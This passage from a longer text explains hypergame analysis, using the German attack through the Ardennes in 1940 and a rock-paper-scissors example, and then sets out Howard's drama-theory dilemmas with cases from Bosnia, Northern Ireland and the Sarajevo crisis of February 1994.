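| **Germany attacks the Maginot line** | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **Germany attacks in the north** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| **Germany attacks through the Ardennes** | 3, 2 | 5, 0 | 2, 3 |

Germany's success depended both on seeing an option that France had missed and on believing that France had missed it. If the German command had believed that France saw the whole table, it would have had to expect a counter-attack in the Ardennes, which would have reduced its result there to 2. Leaving out randomised choices, the only equilibrium of the full table is a German attack in the north while France keeps forces ready for the Ardennes.

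The Ardennes attack makes sense at level 2, where Germany believes that France is playing the smaller game and will therefore move north. In that column Germany's three options rank 2, 3 and 5, so it attacks through the Ardennes. The predicted outcome is 5 for Germany and 0 for France, instead of the 3 and 2 that France expected. The French game does not contain this outcome, so it is a strategic surprise for France and cannot be a strong equilibrium, only a weak one.

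Drawing up the larger table could also have helped the French. For them, a plan to counter-attack in the Ardennes ranks 3, 2 and 3 against the three German attacks, while moving north ranks 3, 2 and 0. The counter-attack plan is therefore much better against the third attack and no worse against the other two. This assumes that keeping forces ready for the Ardennes would not weaken the French defence if the Germans came through Belgium, which a real commander might well dispute. But arguing about that assumption would at least have made the French staff discuss the Ardennes.

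Fraser and Hipel analysed the same case with tests that account for the other side's replies, and got a slightly different answer. According to Brumley, whose software reproduced it, the Ardennes attack is an equilibrium both when France moves north and when it stays to defend the Maginot line. The second result is odd, since the French game gives France a clear reason to go north. It probably comes from a rule that Kovach and colleagues describe, under which an outcome counts as stable for any party that cannot perceive it. France cannot react to an attack it has not imagined, so either French position counts as stable. Germany also has a reason not to move. With the ranks above, it could rise from 3 to 4 by shifting its attack from the Ardennes to the north, but France would then move north and bring it back to 3. The four-step procedure avoids this false result because it takes France's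 choice from France's own game.

The model explains why French forces went to the wrong place, but it explains much less about why they could not recover. Cranfield University's *The Art of Organisational Resilience* dates the start of the Allied collapse to the German crossing of the River Meuse, only three days into the attack. The table omits what either side did in those three days because it reduces the whole campaign to one choice by each command. The numbers in every cell also add up to five, because the model treats one side's gain as the other's equal loss. This is reasonable for two armies in battle, but most disputes allow both sides to gain something.

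### Weighting several possible opponents

The German command in this model is certain about the French plan, whereas Russell Vane's hypergame normal form allows for a party's uncertainty about its opponent. It describes the situation from only that party's point of view, starting with the full game as an expert would see it, with numerical payoffs. The party then lists several versions of its opponent, each playing a different part of the game or playing it differently, and gives each version a weight.

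Trencsenyi and colleagues illustrate the format with rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. One party thinks its opponent probably cannot play scissors, but allows for two other possibilities.

| Version of the opponent | Weight | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot play scissors | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Plays as people do in online games | 0.25 | 0.326 | 0.346 | 0.328 |
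| Plays all three equally often | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| **Weighted average** | | 0.415 | 0.420 | 0.165 |

On these beliefs the party should play paper, which beats rock and loses to scissors, so its expected payoff is 0.415 − 0.165, or about 0.25. The expected payoff is almost 0 for scissors and about −0.25 for rock. Playing all three equally often, which is the equilibrium of the full game, has an expected payoff of 0 against any opponent.

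The risk is that the opponent has worked this out and plays scissors after all. Vane allowed for it with a number *g*, the fear of being outguessed, which is the probability that the party assigns to meeting the worst possible reply. If *E* is the expected payoff of a plan and *W* its worst case, the plan is worth

(1 − *g*)*E* + *gW*.

The expected payoff from playing paper is 0.25(1 − *g*) − *g*, where *g* is the party's estimate of the chance that it will be outguessed. This is positive only when *g* is below about 0.2. Above that, the party should ignore its beliefs about its opponent and play rock, paper and scissors equally often.

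The same reasoning applies to the Ardennes if we treat the ranks as payoffs. Let *q* be the probability that France is playing the smaller game and will move north. Otherwise, it counter-attacks in the Ardennes. Attacking in the Ardennes then has an expected payoff of 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 3*q*, while attacking in the north has a payoff of 3 either way. The Ardennes is the better choice if *q* is above one third, so Germany did not have to think a French move north was likely. A fear of being outguessed, *g*, raises this threshold because the worst case is 2 in the Ardennes and 3 in the north. The condition becomes *q*(1 − *g*) > 1/3.

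But the one-third threshold depends on treating ranks as payoffs. If Germany valued a breakthrough in the Ardennes at 10 instead of 5, the threshold would drop to one eighth, even though its ranking of the outcomes would be the same. The normal form thus reintroduces the numerical payoffs that rankings were meant to avoid. *Mixed Extension of Hypergames and Its Applications to Inspection Games*, by Sasaki, Kobayashi and Kijima, also requires them, because it lets parties in ordinary hypergames randomise their choices. This guarantees that every finite hypergame has at least one weak equilibrium, as Kovach and colleagues note, whereas rankings alone do not.

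Vane's format also lets readers question whether a party was right to dismiss an option, an advantage that doesn't depend on the numbers. Kovach and colleagues point out that when analysts put the fall of France into this form, an option that a party had dismissed stayed in the table with a weight of zero.

### Whether Bayesian games already cover this

A party that assigns probabilities to different possible opponents is close to doing what Harsanyi recommended, so a game theorist may wonder why anyone needs hypergames. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) models uncertainty by giving each party several possible types. A type consists of a party's payoffs and its probabilities for the other parties' types. Every party knows all the possible types, but only its own actual type.

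The objection is strong, because Sasaki and Kijima (2012), in *Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, proved that a Bayesian game can represent any level 1 hypergame. When one party's table leaves out another party, the translation adds the missing party with "does not take part" as its only option. It then adds any missing options, with a payoff so low that nobody would choose them. The tables now differ only in their payoffs. Each table becomes a type, and a party of that type is certain that everyone else sees the same table.

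Applying this to the French game adds an Ardennes row in which Germany does disastrously, so France still expects an attack in the north and still moves north. Sasaki and Kijima show that, in general, the weak equilibria of the hypergame are the same as the choices that the parties' actual types make in the equilibria of the Bayesian game. Their 2016 paper extends the comparison to beliefs about beliefs.

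Economists who use Bayesian games usually assume that all the parties start from the same probabilities, so that their beliefs differ only because they have received different information. Under that assumption, nobody can be certain of something false. Parties in a hypergame often are certain of something false, as France was about the Ardennes. Harsanyi's format can therefore represent a hypergame only without that assumption.

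The Bayesian version also takes more work to analyse. In one of Sasaki and Kijima's examples, two parties have four possible choices each, and the Bayesian version has 48 equilibria of one standard type, which describe only three different outcomes. The equilibria otherwise differ in what imaginary types would do, such as a first party who saw the second party's table. One of the three outcomes is a by-product of the translation, in which each party does something the other has never considered and the filler payoffs make both look content. The original hypergame has two equilibrium outcomes of the same standard type, and an analyst could find them by hand. Sasaki and Kijima add that the usual Bayesian concepts include no counterpart to the strong equilibrium, which analysts use to determine whether a misunderstanding will last.

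The hardest case for the Bayesian translation is an option that a party has never thought of, because the translation describes the party as having considered the option and decided that it would ruin whoever took it. Suppose one French general has decided that an attack through the Ardennes would ruin the attacker, and another has never thought of such an attack. Both would have moved north beforehand, but they may react quite differently when German tanks appear in the Ardennes. The first has to explain why the enemy is doing something so foolish. The second learns that the attack is possible and may see at once that it is a good idea.

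Hypergames don't distinguish a general who never thought of an option from one who dismissed it, as Sasaki and Kijima acknowledge, so this distinction isn't a good argument for using them. A hypergame records that an option is missing from a party's table but not why. Economists have since developed models of unawareness, which are better suited to studying how people respond to a complete surprise. The fall of France, the field's favourite example, isn't even a clear case of unawareness. Brumley writes that France had disregarded the Ardennes as infeasible, and the Bayesian translation handles that quite well.

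Hypergames are easier to defend as a way of getting people to talk. A colonel can compare two tables and see that his tanks appear in only one of them. He would get much less from a list of types and a probability distribution over it. The tables don't show why an option is missing, but an analyst can mark each missing option as "never considered" or "ruled out". Brumley's software does part of this by accepting a question mark for any option that a party doesn't know about. The distinction affects the advice. If the militia has never thought of the tanks, the colonel only has to mention them, but if it has decided that his orders forbid their use, he needs proof that they don't.

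### Whose game is on the page

Sasaki and Kijima remark in their paper on misperceptions that nobody except "God" can know the whole hypergame. In practice the analyst usually takes that role, often without noticing. The larger table for 1940 is supposed to show the German command's view, but Bennett and Dando also treat it as the truth and judge the French view defective against it. They could do this because they were writing almost forty years later and knew where the attack had come. An analyst working during a dispute lacks that hindsight, and the option that decides the outcome may be missing from every table, including the analyst's own.

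It is safer to treat the analyst's version as one more perceived game. This matters most when only one side is in the room. If the colonel's staff fill in a table for the militia, they produce *G*ᵢⱼ, the game that the colonel thinks the militia sees. If they label it *G*ⱼ, the militia's own game, everyone will soon forget that it is a guess. The colonel may then treat the table as evidence and again conclude that the militia is behaving irrationally.

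Each table should carry its owner's name and a date, since perceptions change. Hipel and Dagnino's procedure, which Kovach and colleagues summarise, begins by fixing the point in time to be analysed. Each important entry should have a source, such as something the party said, wrote or did, or else be marked "guess". The analyst can then reverse each guess and solve the game again. A guess doesn't matter if the result stays the same, but if the result changes, someone should try to find out whether the guess is right before acting on the analysis.

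Extra levels of belief need the same discipline, because with enough of them almost any behaviour looks rational. Trencsenyi has written a program that searches for beliefs to fit a given outcome. A further level is worth adding if it changes what somebody would do and if there is evidence for it apart from the behaviour it is meant to explain. The second level in the model of the fall of France meets the first condition, since without it Germany would attack in the north. The model is weaker on the second condition, because it assumes that the Germans had intelligence about the French plan, and only the historical record can show whether they did.

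At the roadblock, the colonel might wonder whether the militia knows that he knows it thinks he is not free to act. Modelling this third level of belief requires eight tables, which could take his staff an afternoon. They can leave it out if, whatever the tables showed, he would ask his superiors to confirm his orders in public.

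## Finding the dilemmas in a confrontation

Suppose the colonel's superiors do confirm his orders in public. The militia now knows that he may use his tanks, and he knows that it knows. The two sides may still distrust each other, but each can say what it wants and what it will do if refused. Drama theorists begin at this point. Their options table lists what the parties have conveyed to one another, which may differ from what any of them privately believes. The table would leave out anti-tank weapons that the militia has hidden well, but include them if the militia has none and has convincingly pretended otherwise.

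### Reading the table

Howard's example begins after a UN commander and an ethnic militia have signed an agreement. The commander had bombarded the militia's headquarters until the militia promised to stop attacking villages and to let people move freely, and he promised aid in return. The attacks have stopped, but the roadblocks are still up and the commander hasn't sent the aid.

| | P | t | d | b |
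|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commander:** give aid | yes | no | no | yes |
| **Commander:** open the roads by force | no | yes | no | no |
| **Commander:** bombard headquarters | no | no | no | no |
| **Militia:** allow free movement | yes (?) | no | no | no |
| **Militia:** resume ethnic cleansing | no | no | no | no |

Both parties have the same position, P, in which each keeps its word. The commander's fallback is to open the roads by force, and the militia's is to keep blocking them. Together these fallbacks make up the threatened future, t. Column d is the future that results if present policies continue. In column b, the commander sends aid but the militia keeps the roads closed. Howard discusses that future but leaves it out of his table. The question mark means the commander doubts the militia's promise.

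Filling in these columns takes judgement. A party can convey a threat while denying it. In Howard's example, a Russian president says he has no intention of invading a neighbour but that it should still drop its anti-Russian policies. The invasion belongs in his fallback. A position should contain only what a party would risk the threatened future for. The analyst leaves everything else in that column open so that wishes aren't mistaken for demands.

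### The six phases

Howard divides a confrontation into scene-setting, buildup, climax, resolution, conflict and implementation. In scene-setting, an event such as a new roadblock gives the parties a common problem. The facts then have to stay stable for a while, because the parties can't settle anything if news keeps upsetting what they have just agreed. Howard tells of an army chief who locked two feuding politicians in a hotel room, with the phones cut off, until they came to terms. Shutting out news can also be disastrous. Before the Arnhem landings in 1944, a reconnaissance pilot saw German tanks where British paratroopers were due to drop, but senior staff, who had worked hard to agree on the plan, ignored his report.

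During the buildup, the parties try out demands and threats until each has taken a position it presents as final. Howard calls this the moment of truth. If they all have the same position and trust one another to carry it out, they enter the resolution phase and work through the details. Otherwise they are at the climax, and something has to change: a position, a threat, the list of options or parties, or what somebody wants. A change sends them back to the buildup, because the others have to hear about it and believe it. If nothing changes, they break off talks and enter the conflict phase, where each side decides separately whether to carry out its threats.

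The parties can still turn back at that point. In September 1995 the American negotiator Richard Holbrooke told the Serbian president, Slobodan Milosevic, and the Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladic to withdraw their guns from around Sarajevo, or NATO would go on bombing. Mladic refused and Holbrooke walked out. Milosevic then warned Mladic that NATO would destroy his army. Mladic gave way, and the Serbs called Holbrooke back.

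Implementation comes last. The parties may keep their agreement or betray it, as Germany did when it attacked the Soviet Union in 1941. They may also carry out their threats or fail to, which Howard calls flunking them. New information can also interrupt a confrontation and start a different one, as Pearl Harbor did while Britain and the United States were arguing over whether America should enter the war.

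Howard treats everything the parties do before implementation as a message, including limited violence, so they should avoid anything they can't undo. A threat also loses its force once there is nothing left to threaten. He repeats a story, possibly apocryphal, in which NATO phoned a Bosnian Serb leader and told him to look out of the window at his car park, which a British jet would reach in two minutes. The leader changed his mind. If the jet had already destroyed the car park, NATO could no longer have threatened to destroy it.

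### The six dilemmas of the 1999 book

At the moment of truth, the analyst checks the table for six patterns. Here *p*ᵢ is party *i*'s position, *t* is the threatened future, and *r*ᵢ is *i*'s ranking, where higher numbers are better. When a party or group "moves", it changes only its own choices.

| Dilemma | What troubles party *i* | Pattern in the table |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation** | It is tempted to break its own promise | A group that includes *i* can move from *p*ᵢ to a future that every member likes at least as well |
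| **Trust** | Others are tempted to break theirs | A group that excludes *i* can move from *p*ᵢ to a future that every member likes at least as well |
| **Deterrence** | Party *j* would rather face the threats than accept *i*'s position | *r*ⱼ(*t*) > *r*ⱼ(*p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ differ |
| **Inducement** | Giving in to *j* would be no worse than facing the threats | *r*ᵢ(*p*ⱼ) ≥ *r*ᵢ(*t*), where *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ differ |
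| **Threat** | It is tempted not to do what it threatened | *i* can move from *t* to a future *y* with *r*ᵢ(*y*) ≥ *r*ᵢ(*t*) |
| **Positioning** | It is arguing against a position it likes better than its own | *r*ᵢ(*p*ⱼ) > *r*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ) |

A party facing a dilemma can resolve it by changing its position, making its threat or promise believable, inventing a new option, or changing what it wants. It can also pretend to have done any of these.

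### Agreeing on everything except whether to believe it

The UN commander and the militia have the same position, so neither needs to persuade the other. But the militia prefers b to P and can reach it by leaving the roadblocks up after the aid arrives. This gives the militia a cooperation dilemma and the commander a trust dilemma. Howard separates the two, though they look like one difficulty, because the two sides may want to deal with it in opposite ways. The commander wants to make the militia keep its promise, while the militia might be glad of an excuse to withdraw it.

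The militia can say openly that it won't allow free movement after all, which ends the pretence but exposes it to the commander's threat. It can ask for a compromise on the grounds that its followers would never accept the full agreement. Or it can make the promise credible. For example, its leader might announce on the radio that he will punish anyone who puts up a roadblock. Breaking the promise would then damage his reputation.

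The commander could drop the demand or offer the militia more for complying. He could also remove the temptation with an automatic penalty. Howard suggests telling the militia that a satellite will spot any rebuilt roadblock and that rocket fire will follow. He advises a friendly tone, since the commander is asking for cooperation and should sound as if he expects to get it.

The militia's roadblocks bring in money, keep refugees from returning and let it watch groups that might threaten it. Howard thinks that, with so much to lose, the militia would not become sincere just by feeling friendly and wanting to be believed.

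The definitions refer to groups because a party may need help to break its word. Howard's example is a drunk whose wife will leave unless he stops drinking. He promises to stop, but a visiting friend buys the drink, and both men would be happier if the husband kept drinking. An analyst who looked only at what each man could do alone would miss this temptation. The husband can remove it by telling his friend to leave.

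Mistaking one dilemma for another can lead a party to choose a remedy that fails. In Howard's account of the Vietnam negotiations, the United States offered to leave if North Vietnam promised not to invade the South, but nobody could trust such a promise. The United States bombed Hanoi until the North Vietnamese agreed, which is a remedy for a deterrence dilemma. It got the promise, still could not believe it, left anyway, and the North invaded. Howard suggests that keeping American forces nearby to punish an invasion would have fitted the problem better. He admits that he is simplifying, and the case can also be read differently. If Washington mainly wanted to get out, it may have understood the trust dilemma and accepted it.

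### When the positions differ

Howard's local commander has told the militia to take down a roadblock or he will remove it by force. Suppose the militia's only fallback is to refuse. The commander would rather clear the road himself than leave it blocked, so the refusal puts no pressure on him, and the militia has a deterrence dilemma. The militia can eliminate this dilemma by threatening to fire on his troops, because he would rather leave the roadblock up than take casualties, even though he would answer with air strikes. The threat gives the commander an inducement dilemma.

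The obvious way out of a deterrence dilemma is to make a harsher threat, but the other side may respond in kind. A party can instead improve its offer. At Camp David in 1978, President Carter made agreement more attractive to Egypt and Israel by promising both large sums in aid. Howard thinks harsher threats and better offers work best together, because evident concern for the other side's interests weakens those on that side who want to escalate.

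Evidence can also change how the other side ranks the futures. At the Dayton peace talks in 1995, Holbrooke used a computer-simulated flight over a map of Bosnia to show Milosevic and the president of Montenegro that the area still in dispute was empty mountain. He wanted to convince them that they had little to gain by holding out, without changing the American threats or offers.

A party with an inducement dilemma can accept its rival's position, persuade itself that conflict would be better, or look for a position that both can share. It can also do nothing for a long time. Both superpowers had inducement dilemmas throughout the Cold War, because each would have preferred giving in at any particular confrontation to a nuclear war, and each knew this about the other. Howard accepts this and says that such balanced situations are normal in civilised relations, including trade talks. He argues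 that the dilemma still puts pressure on the parties, but towards a common position.

That is a good answer for superpowers that kept negotiating, but it is less convincing for the West in Bosnia. By Howard's own account, Western governments spent several years demanding an end to ethnic cleansing while the Serbs clearly preferred economic sanctions to stopping. If a government can leave a deterrence dilemma unresolved for that long, finding the dilemma reveals a weakness in its policy but does little to predict when the policy will change.

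The threat dilemma often accompanies the inducement dilemma. In an inducement dilemma, a party asks whether it would be better to give in to its rival, whereas in a threat dilemma it asks whether it would rather do something other than what it threatened, even if that means doing nothing. In Athens in May 1993, the envoy Cyrus Vance told Bosnian Serb leaders that the US Air Force was ready to turn Bosnia and Serbia into a wasteland. They signed a peace plan, but their parliament rejected it, and the United States and its European allies then could not agree to bomb.

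A government in this position can replace the threat with one it would carry out, or begin carrying it out in a way it can stop. It can also find reasons to prefer carrying it out, such as honour or the need to keep commitments. Howard argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is misleading here, because willingness to act on a threat makes action unnecessary. But if the threat fails, the same appeals to honour may lead the government into a war it never thought worth fighting.

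Positioning dilemmas arise when a party gives up its preferred position as unrealistic and then has to argue against former allies. Before 1997 the British government and Northern Ireland's Unionists, who wanted to remain in the United Kingdom, agreed that the IRA had to give up some weapons before its political wing, Sinn Fein, could join peace talks. The IRA preferred continued violence to that, so the demand put no pressure on it. Tony Blair's new government switched to the IRA's position, a ceasefire without disarmament. It still preferred the Unionists' position and could only tell them that it would not work. Blair also made clear that talks would go ahead without the Unionists if necessary. They disliked that prospect more than talks without disarmament, so they joined. This ended the British dilemma because nobody was left defending the old position.

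### A table with no dilemmas

If none of the six dilemmas is present, all the parties have the same position and no group can gain by abandoning it. This follows from the definitions. Suppose *i* and *j* have different positions. If *j* prefers the threatened future to *i*'s position, *i* has a deterrence dilemma. If it doesn't, *j* has an inducement dilemma. A table free of both dilemmas can therefore contain only one position. If some group could leave that position without loss to any member, each member would have a cooperation dilemma. Howard adds that a threat dilemma may remain without doing harm, since parties who agree and trust one another don't need threats.

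The result is correct but weaker than it seems. It covers only what is in the table, and the parties may still disagree over the details. One party may also be lying, in which case the dilemmas still exist but no longer show in what the parties say.

Most importantly, the shared position may be terrible. Suppose two countries threaten war, and each removes its inducement dilemma by coming to prefer war to the other's demands. Each then has a deterrence dilemma, so it vilifies its enemy and threatens something worse, which the enemy must then come to prefer to giving in. If this continues until each side ranks total war above any compromise, war is their common position and no dilemma remains. Howard uses the same reasoning to explain how neighbours in Bosnia and Rwanda came to massacre one another. He calls such endings tragic and advises interrupting the cycle early by using inducement dilemmas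 as a reason to negotiate. Removing dilemmas is therefore a poor goal in itself, and an analyst has to ask what removing each one leads to.

### Why emotion comes into it

Howard thinks that people can seldom do all of this without emotion, just by looking at the table and picking the best way out. A party at the climax faces a contradiction, such as needing to threaten something it doesn't want to do, and he hypothesizes that this arouses the emotion that overcomes friction.

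The emotion is also a signal. Someone who sulkily promises to do what he would rather not do convinces nobody. Warmth suggests that his preferences are changing, but anyone with something to gain can fake it, so the speaker also has to supply reasons and evidence. These persuade best when they appeal to interests that both sides share, since such interests give the speaker a motive to keep his word. Howard expects different emotions to accompany different ways out of a dilemma.

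| Way out | Emotion |
|---|---|
| Making a promise believable, or helping another party keep one | Goodwill |
| Giving up a position one cared about | Sorrow or despair |
| Giving up a position one was happy to lose | Detachment, scepticism |
| Making a threat harsher | Anger, indignation |
| Making an offer more attractive | Sympathy |
| Learning to prefer conflict to giving in, or resolving to carry out a threat | Defiance, a feeling of having been forced into it |
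| Learning to believe in a position one has adopted | Guilt or embarrassment, then a convert's zeal |

Much of this is familiar from ordinary life, but Howard supports it with anecdotes and argument rather than measurements. He also allows many exceptions. An expressionless face can convey anger. Highly principled people may promise without warmth, because they take it for granted that they will keep their word. A threat that someone would be glad to carry out is really a warning, and sounds more convincing when delivered calmly. With so many exceptions, almost any behaviour fits some way of resolving a dilemma, and an analyst who already knows what happened can always find a row of the table to match it.

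A fair test would have to predict the emotion from the table before anyone observed it. Some of Howard's claims are specific enough to test this way. For example, he expects anger to make a threat more believable when the guns are already pointing at someone than when they will take three weeks to arrive, because everyone knows anger fades.

A negotiator can use the table without accepting the theory behind it. If the commander wants to reassure the militia, the advice to take a friendly tone is sensible whether or not dilemmas cause emotions.

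### What changed in the later versions

*Confronting complexity*, an article that presents the method to complex-systems researchers as confrontation management, gives a set of dilemmas partway between the 1999 list and the current one. It renames deterrence "persuasion" and inducement "rejection", keeps threat, cooperation and trust, and drops positioning. The article itself mixes up the versions, mentioning six kinds of tension in one place and five in another. Its list of five includes "threat" twice, the second time with the definition of trust.

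In version 2.5, the current one, the analyst starts from what a party says it will do and asks whether the others believe it. For example, party A might announce what it will do about an option that matters to party B.

| | B believes A | B doubts A |
|---|---|---|
| **A says it will do what B wants** | No dilemma | A has a cooperation dilemma and B a trust dilemma |
| **A says it will not do what B wants** | B has a persuasion dilemma | A has a rejection dilemma |

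A party faces the fifth dilemma, sufficiency, when its threatened action does not put enough pressure on the other side to change its mind. Analysts also record whether B thinks A is unwilling or unable to do what it says.

A pay dispute in *Confronting complexity* shows how the dilemmas' labels change. Samantha wants a rise now and threatens to resign. Her boss offers one later and doubts that she would resign. She would rather accept his offer than lose her job, and he would rather lose her than pay now.

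| What is wrong for Samantha | 1999 book | Intermediate set | Version 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her boss refuses to pay now, and she believes him | No separate name | No separate name | Persuasion |
| He would rather lose her than pay now | Deterrence | Persuasion | Sufficiency |
| She would rather accept his offer than resign | Inducement | Rejection | None, unless he doubts her |
| He doubts that she would resign | Threat | Threat | Rejection |

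The analysis is useful to her whichever of these names is used. Making her threat more convincing, perhaps by showing her boss another job offer, would only lose her the job, because he would let her go even if he believed her. In the article, she gives up the threat and accepts a later rise if he stops asking her to work late. This option was not in the original table, and he is willing to agree to it, but they still have to trust each other to keep the agreement.

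Howard's simplification saves a lot of work. To find the militia's cooperation dilemma with the 1999 method, an analyst has to think of column b and establish that the militia prefers it to P. With the later version, the analyst needs only the commander's question mark. People in a dispute readily say what they doubt, but find it hard to rank futures that nobody has mentioned.

Distinguishing between unwilling and unable parties is also an improvement. If the militia's leaders want to open the roads but can't control the villagers, threatening the leaders achieves little, and the commander might do better to help them impose their authority.

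However, version 2.5 misses some problems that the 1999 definitions catch. Under the 1999 definition, a party that would secretly rather give in has an inducement dilemma even if everyone believes its bluff. In version 2.5, it has no rejection dilemma until somebody doubts it. An adviser working privately for one side may therefore want to use the older test as well, to find out which threats the client would abandon if challenged. Version 2.5 also has no counterpart to the positioning dilemma, although Blair's difficulty with the Unionists was real.

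### Sarajevo, February 1994

Howard's longest example, which he based on published accounts, uses the 1999 definitions and follows a single crisis through several tables. On 5 February 1994 an explosion in a Sarajevo market killed nearly 70 people. The Bosnian Serbs, who were shelling the city from the surrounding hills, denied responsibility and blamed the city's mainly Muslim defenders. The UN commander, General Sir Michael Rose, had to get both sides to stop firing and get the Serbs to withdraw their heavy weapons or place them under UN control.

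The Bosnian government refused to attend the talks. Its president, Alija Izetbegovic, hoped that the international outcry would bring air strikes against the Serbs and an end to the arms embargo on his own forces. In the first table, the threatened future is continued shelling. The Serbs preferred this to a ceasefire because they were winning ground, and the government preferred it because it might bring foreign help. Rose therefore had a deterrence dilemma with both sides.

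Rose removed one of the dilemmas by inventing an option. While Izetbegovic was giving an interview to CNN, Rose angrily let him know that if the government stayed away from the talks, he would publicly blame the Muslims for the explosion and for blocking a ceasefire. In the threatened future, the government would now lose the sympathy it was counting on, so it preferred Rose's position. The new threat gave Rose a threat dilemma, since he would have lost his impartiality by blaming one side, but in Howard's view his anger made the threat believable. Izetbegovic broke off the interview, and his commanders came to the talks.

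The definitions alone do not explain why Rose turned on the government, since he had the same deterrence dilemma with the Serbs and could have threatened them instead. Howard's explanation is that the Serbs had at least agreed to talk, and that the media and Western opinion had already demonised them so much that Rose would have needed little further demonising to justify turning against them. This is plausible, but it relies on knowledge of the situation that is not in the table.

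NATO then told the Serbs to cease fire and withdraw their weapons or face bombing. The Serbs had formally accepted Rose's terms by this time, yet they reacted defiantly, threatening to shoot down 40 aircraft in the first wave and to attack UN staff. Howard therefore records them as opposing the terms. His rule is that when a party's words and emotions conflict, and it openly argues for something else, the analyst should go by the emotions. The rule is sensible for a negotiator, but it weakens the case as evidence for the theory. An analyst who has used the Serbs' anger to work out their position can't then use the same anger to confirm the theory's prediction for parties with that position.

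Oddly, the Serbs had no dilemmas in the new table. They did not fear the threatened future, because they expected Russia to side with them against NATO. To examine this, Howard draws up a second table with the United States, Britain, Russia and the Bosnian Serbs as the parties. It shows that Russia had a threat dilemma of its own. Backing the Serbs during a NATO bombing campaign could have revived the confrontation between East and West, which Moscow did not want.

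The British prime minister, John Major, flew to Moscow, and Russia changed its position. It would support the Serbs and send troops to supervise the withdrawal of their weapons, but only if they complied. By implication, if they refused, they would face the bombing alone. This change gave the Serbs both a deterrence and an inducement dilemma. It also gave them an attractive way out, which Howard thinks they liked even better than their own original position. They accepted the Russian proposal, and cheering crowds met the Russian troops.

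| Stage | UN or Western dilemmas | Bosnian government | Bosnian Serbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government refuses talks | Deterrence, trust | Deterrence, trust | None |
| Rose threatens to blame the Muslims | Deterrence (Serbs only), inducement, threat, trust | Deterrence, inducement, trust | None |
| NATO issues its ultimatum | Deterrence, inducement, threat, trust | Deterrence, trust, cooperation, positioning | None |
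| Russia makes its support conditional | Trust; for Britain also inducement | Not in this table | Deterrence, inducement |
| All accept the ceasefire | Trust | Cooperation | Cooperation |

The crisis ended in the same pattern as the example of the commander and the militia. Everyone held the same position, but nobody could rely on the others to keep to it. The Serbs wanted to take more ground while they could, and the government still hoped that renewed fighting would bring in the West. Rose's next task would have been to make breaking the ceasefire less attractive to both sides through monitoring, credible penalties and some rewards.

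Howard argues that an analysis made at the time could have helped Rose earlier. Rose spent the ten days of the ultimatum softening his terms for the Serbs, with little success, until Russia's change of position rescued him. He might instead have told them, after checking with his superiors, that Russia would not stand by them. Howard concedes that hindsight makes his version "questionable, if not useless" as a test of the theory.

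He also says that dilemmas do not determine which way out a party will take. At each stage of the crisis there were several. An analyst can predict that a party will try to get rid of its dilemmas, but must look outside the table to see what means it has of doing so. *Confronting complexity* takes the same view and describes finding a particular change as a creative act beyond the formal model. The prediction that a party will try to get rid of its dilemmas is scientifically weak, because giving in, escalating, lying or making a better offer would confirm it equally well.

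It is more useful for deciding what to ask. In the table for the ultimatum, "none" beside the Serbs meant that neither the UN's offers nor NATO's threats were putting pressure on them. A staff officer who noticed this would have wanted to know what made them feel so safe, and whether Russia really meant to back them.

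## Running the analysis with the people involved

To answer such questions, the officer has to ask people, and their answers will depend on who is asking and who will see the result. An analyst may advise one party in private, act as a neutral facilitator for all of them, or work from public documents without meeting anyone. The resulting tables look the same, but some of their entries are much less reliable.

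### From the first interview to the last session

A private adviser works for one party to the dispute, usually a decision-maker and a few advisers. Bennett and Tait (1993), in *INTERACT*, recommend building the model during the meeting so the clients can follow it and treat it as their own. Bennett and Tait avoid the word "game" because it makes people think of something trivial with winners and losers. The group sketches who is involved and which disputes affect one another, then picks one dispute and builds a table for it, starting with no more than eight or ten options. Anyone can go back and change an entry. By the last session, the clients should have agreed on what to do and say now, how to respond to the others' moves, and what they still need to find out.

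Howard's play about an imaginary peace operation shows how he would divide the work. A general has an hour before a press conference, and an analyst on his staff draws the table on a flipchart. The general supplies every assumption about the situation. The analyst questions some of them, because he knows which dilemmas depend on the answers, but he accepts the reply once he is sure the general has understood the question.

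They consider threatening air strikes against a rebel force, which the general would hate to order because they would stop his relief convoys. Someone mentions that the rebels might retaliate against UN staff, and the analyst adds this option to the table. The general had been planning to calm the Western calls for intervention. He sees that those calls make his threat believable, because they could force him to carry it out, and decides to stop resisting them in public. The scene is fiction and the general is unusually quick to understand, but he reverses his plan without anybody calculating an equilibrium. Once he has acted, the analyst draws a new table, because the other parties will have changed their positions too.

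A neutral facilitator starts by interviewing each group separately. In Howard's hypothetical example, one military force is negotiating an agreement to cooperate with another. Its negotiators want to make a commitment, but its suppliers aren't sure they can provide what would be promised. The facilitator notes each group's views without criticism, so that both will recognise themselves in the model, and then shows both groups the same table. The two groups agree that the suppliers will make every effort but the negotiators will make no formal promise. Each group then asks its own people to confirm this compromise.

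In a second round of interviews, the facilitator finds that each side means to keep the bargain but distrusts the other. The facilitator draws a new table with two trust dilemmas, which the two sides discuss. The work ends when another round of interviews shows that both sides agree and believe each other.

### What people will admit

| Setting | What speaks for it | How far to trust the stated preferences |
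|---|---|---|
| Private adviser to one party | The client can admit weaknesses | The client's are fairly reliable; the others' are guesses |
| Neutral facilitator with all parties | Each party can correct what the others believe about it | Every answer is also a bargaining move |
| Analyst using public documents | Nobody has to give permission, and readers can check the sources | The parties chose their words to influence others |

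The colonel can tell his own analyst that he would rather leave the roadblock up than lose soldiers, which he would never say in front of the militia. But clients can also mislead their advisers, for example when a general wants support for a decision he has already made and his staff don't like to contradict him. The other parties' rankings are a bigger problem. Bennett and Tait point out that their models can't represent missing information, so the analyst has to enter a definite guess.

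Howard claims that a facilitated analysis can be made deception-proof. Suppose the suppliers insist that they would rather have no agreement than accept the negotiators' terms, and the negotiators doubt it. The facilitator, without judging who is right, tells the suppliers that what matters is whether the negotiators believe them. She asks for evidence and for arguments that appeal to interests both sides share. The two sides may discover interests they hadn't noticed as they try to convince each other.

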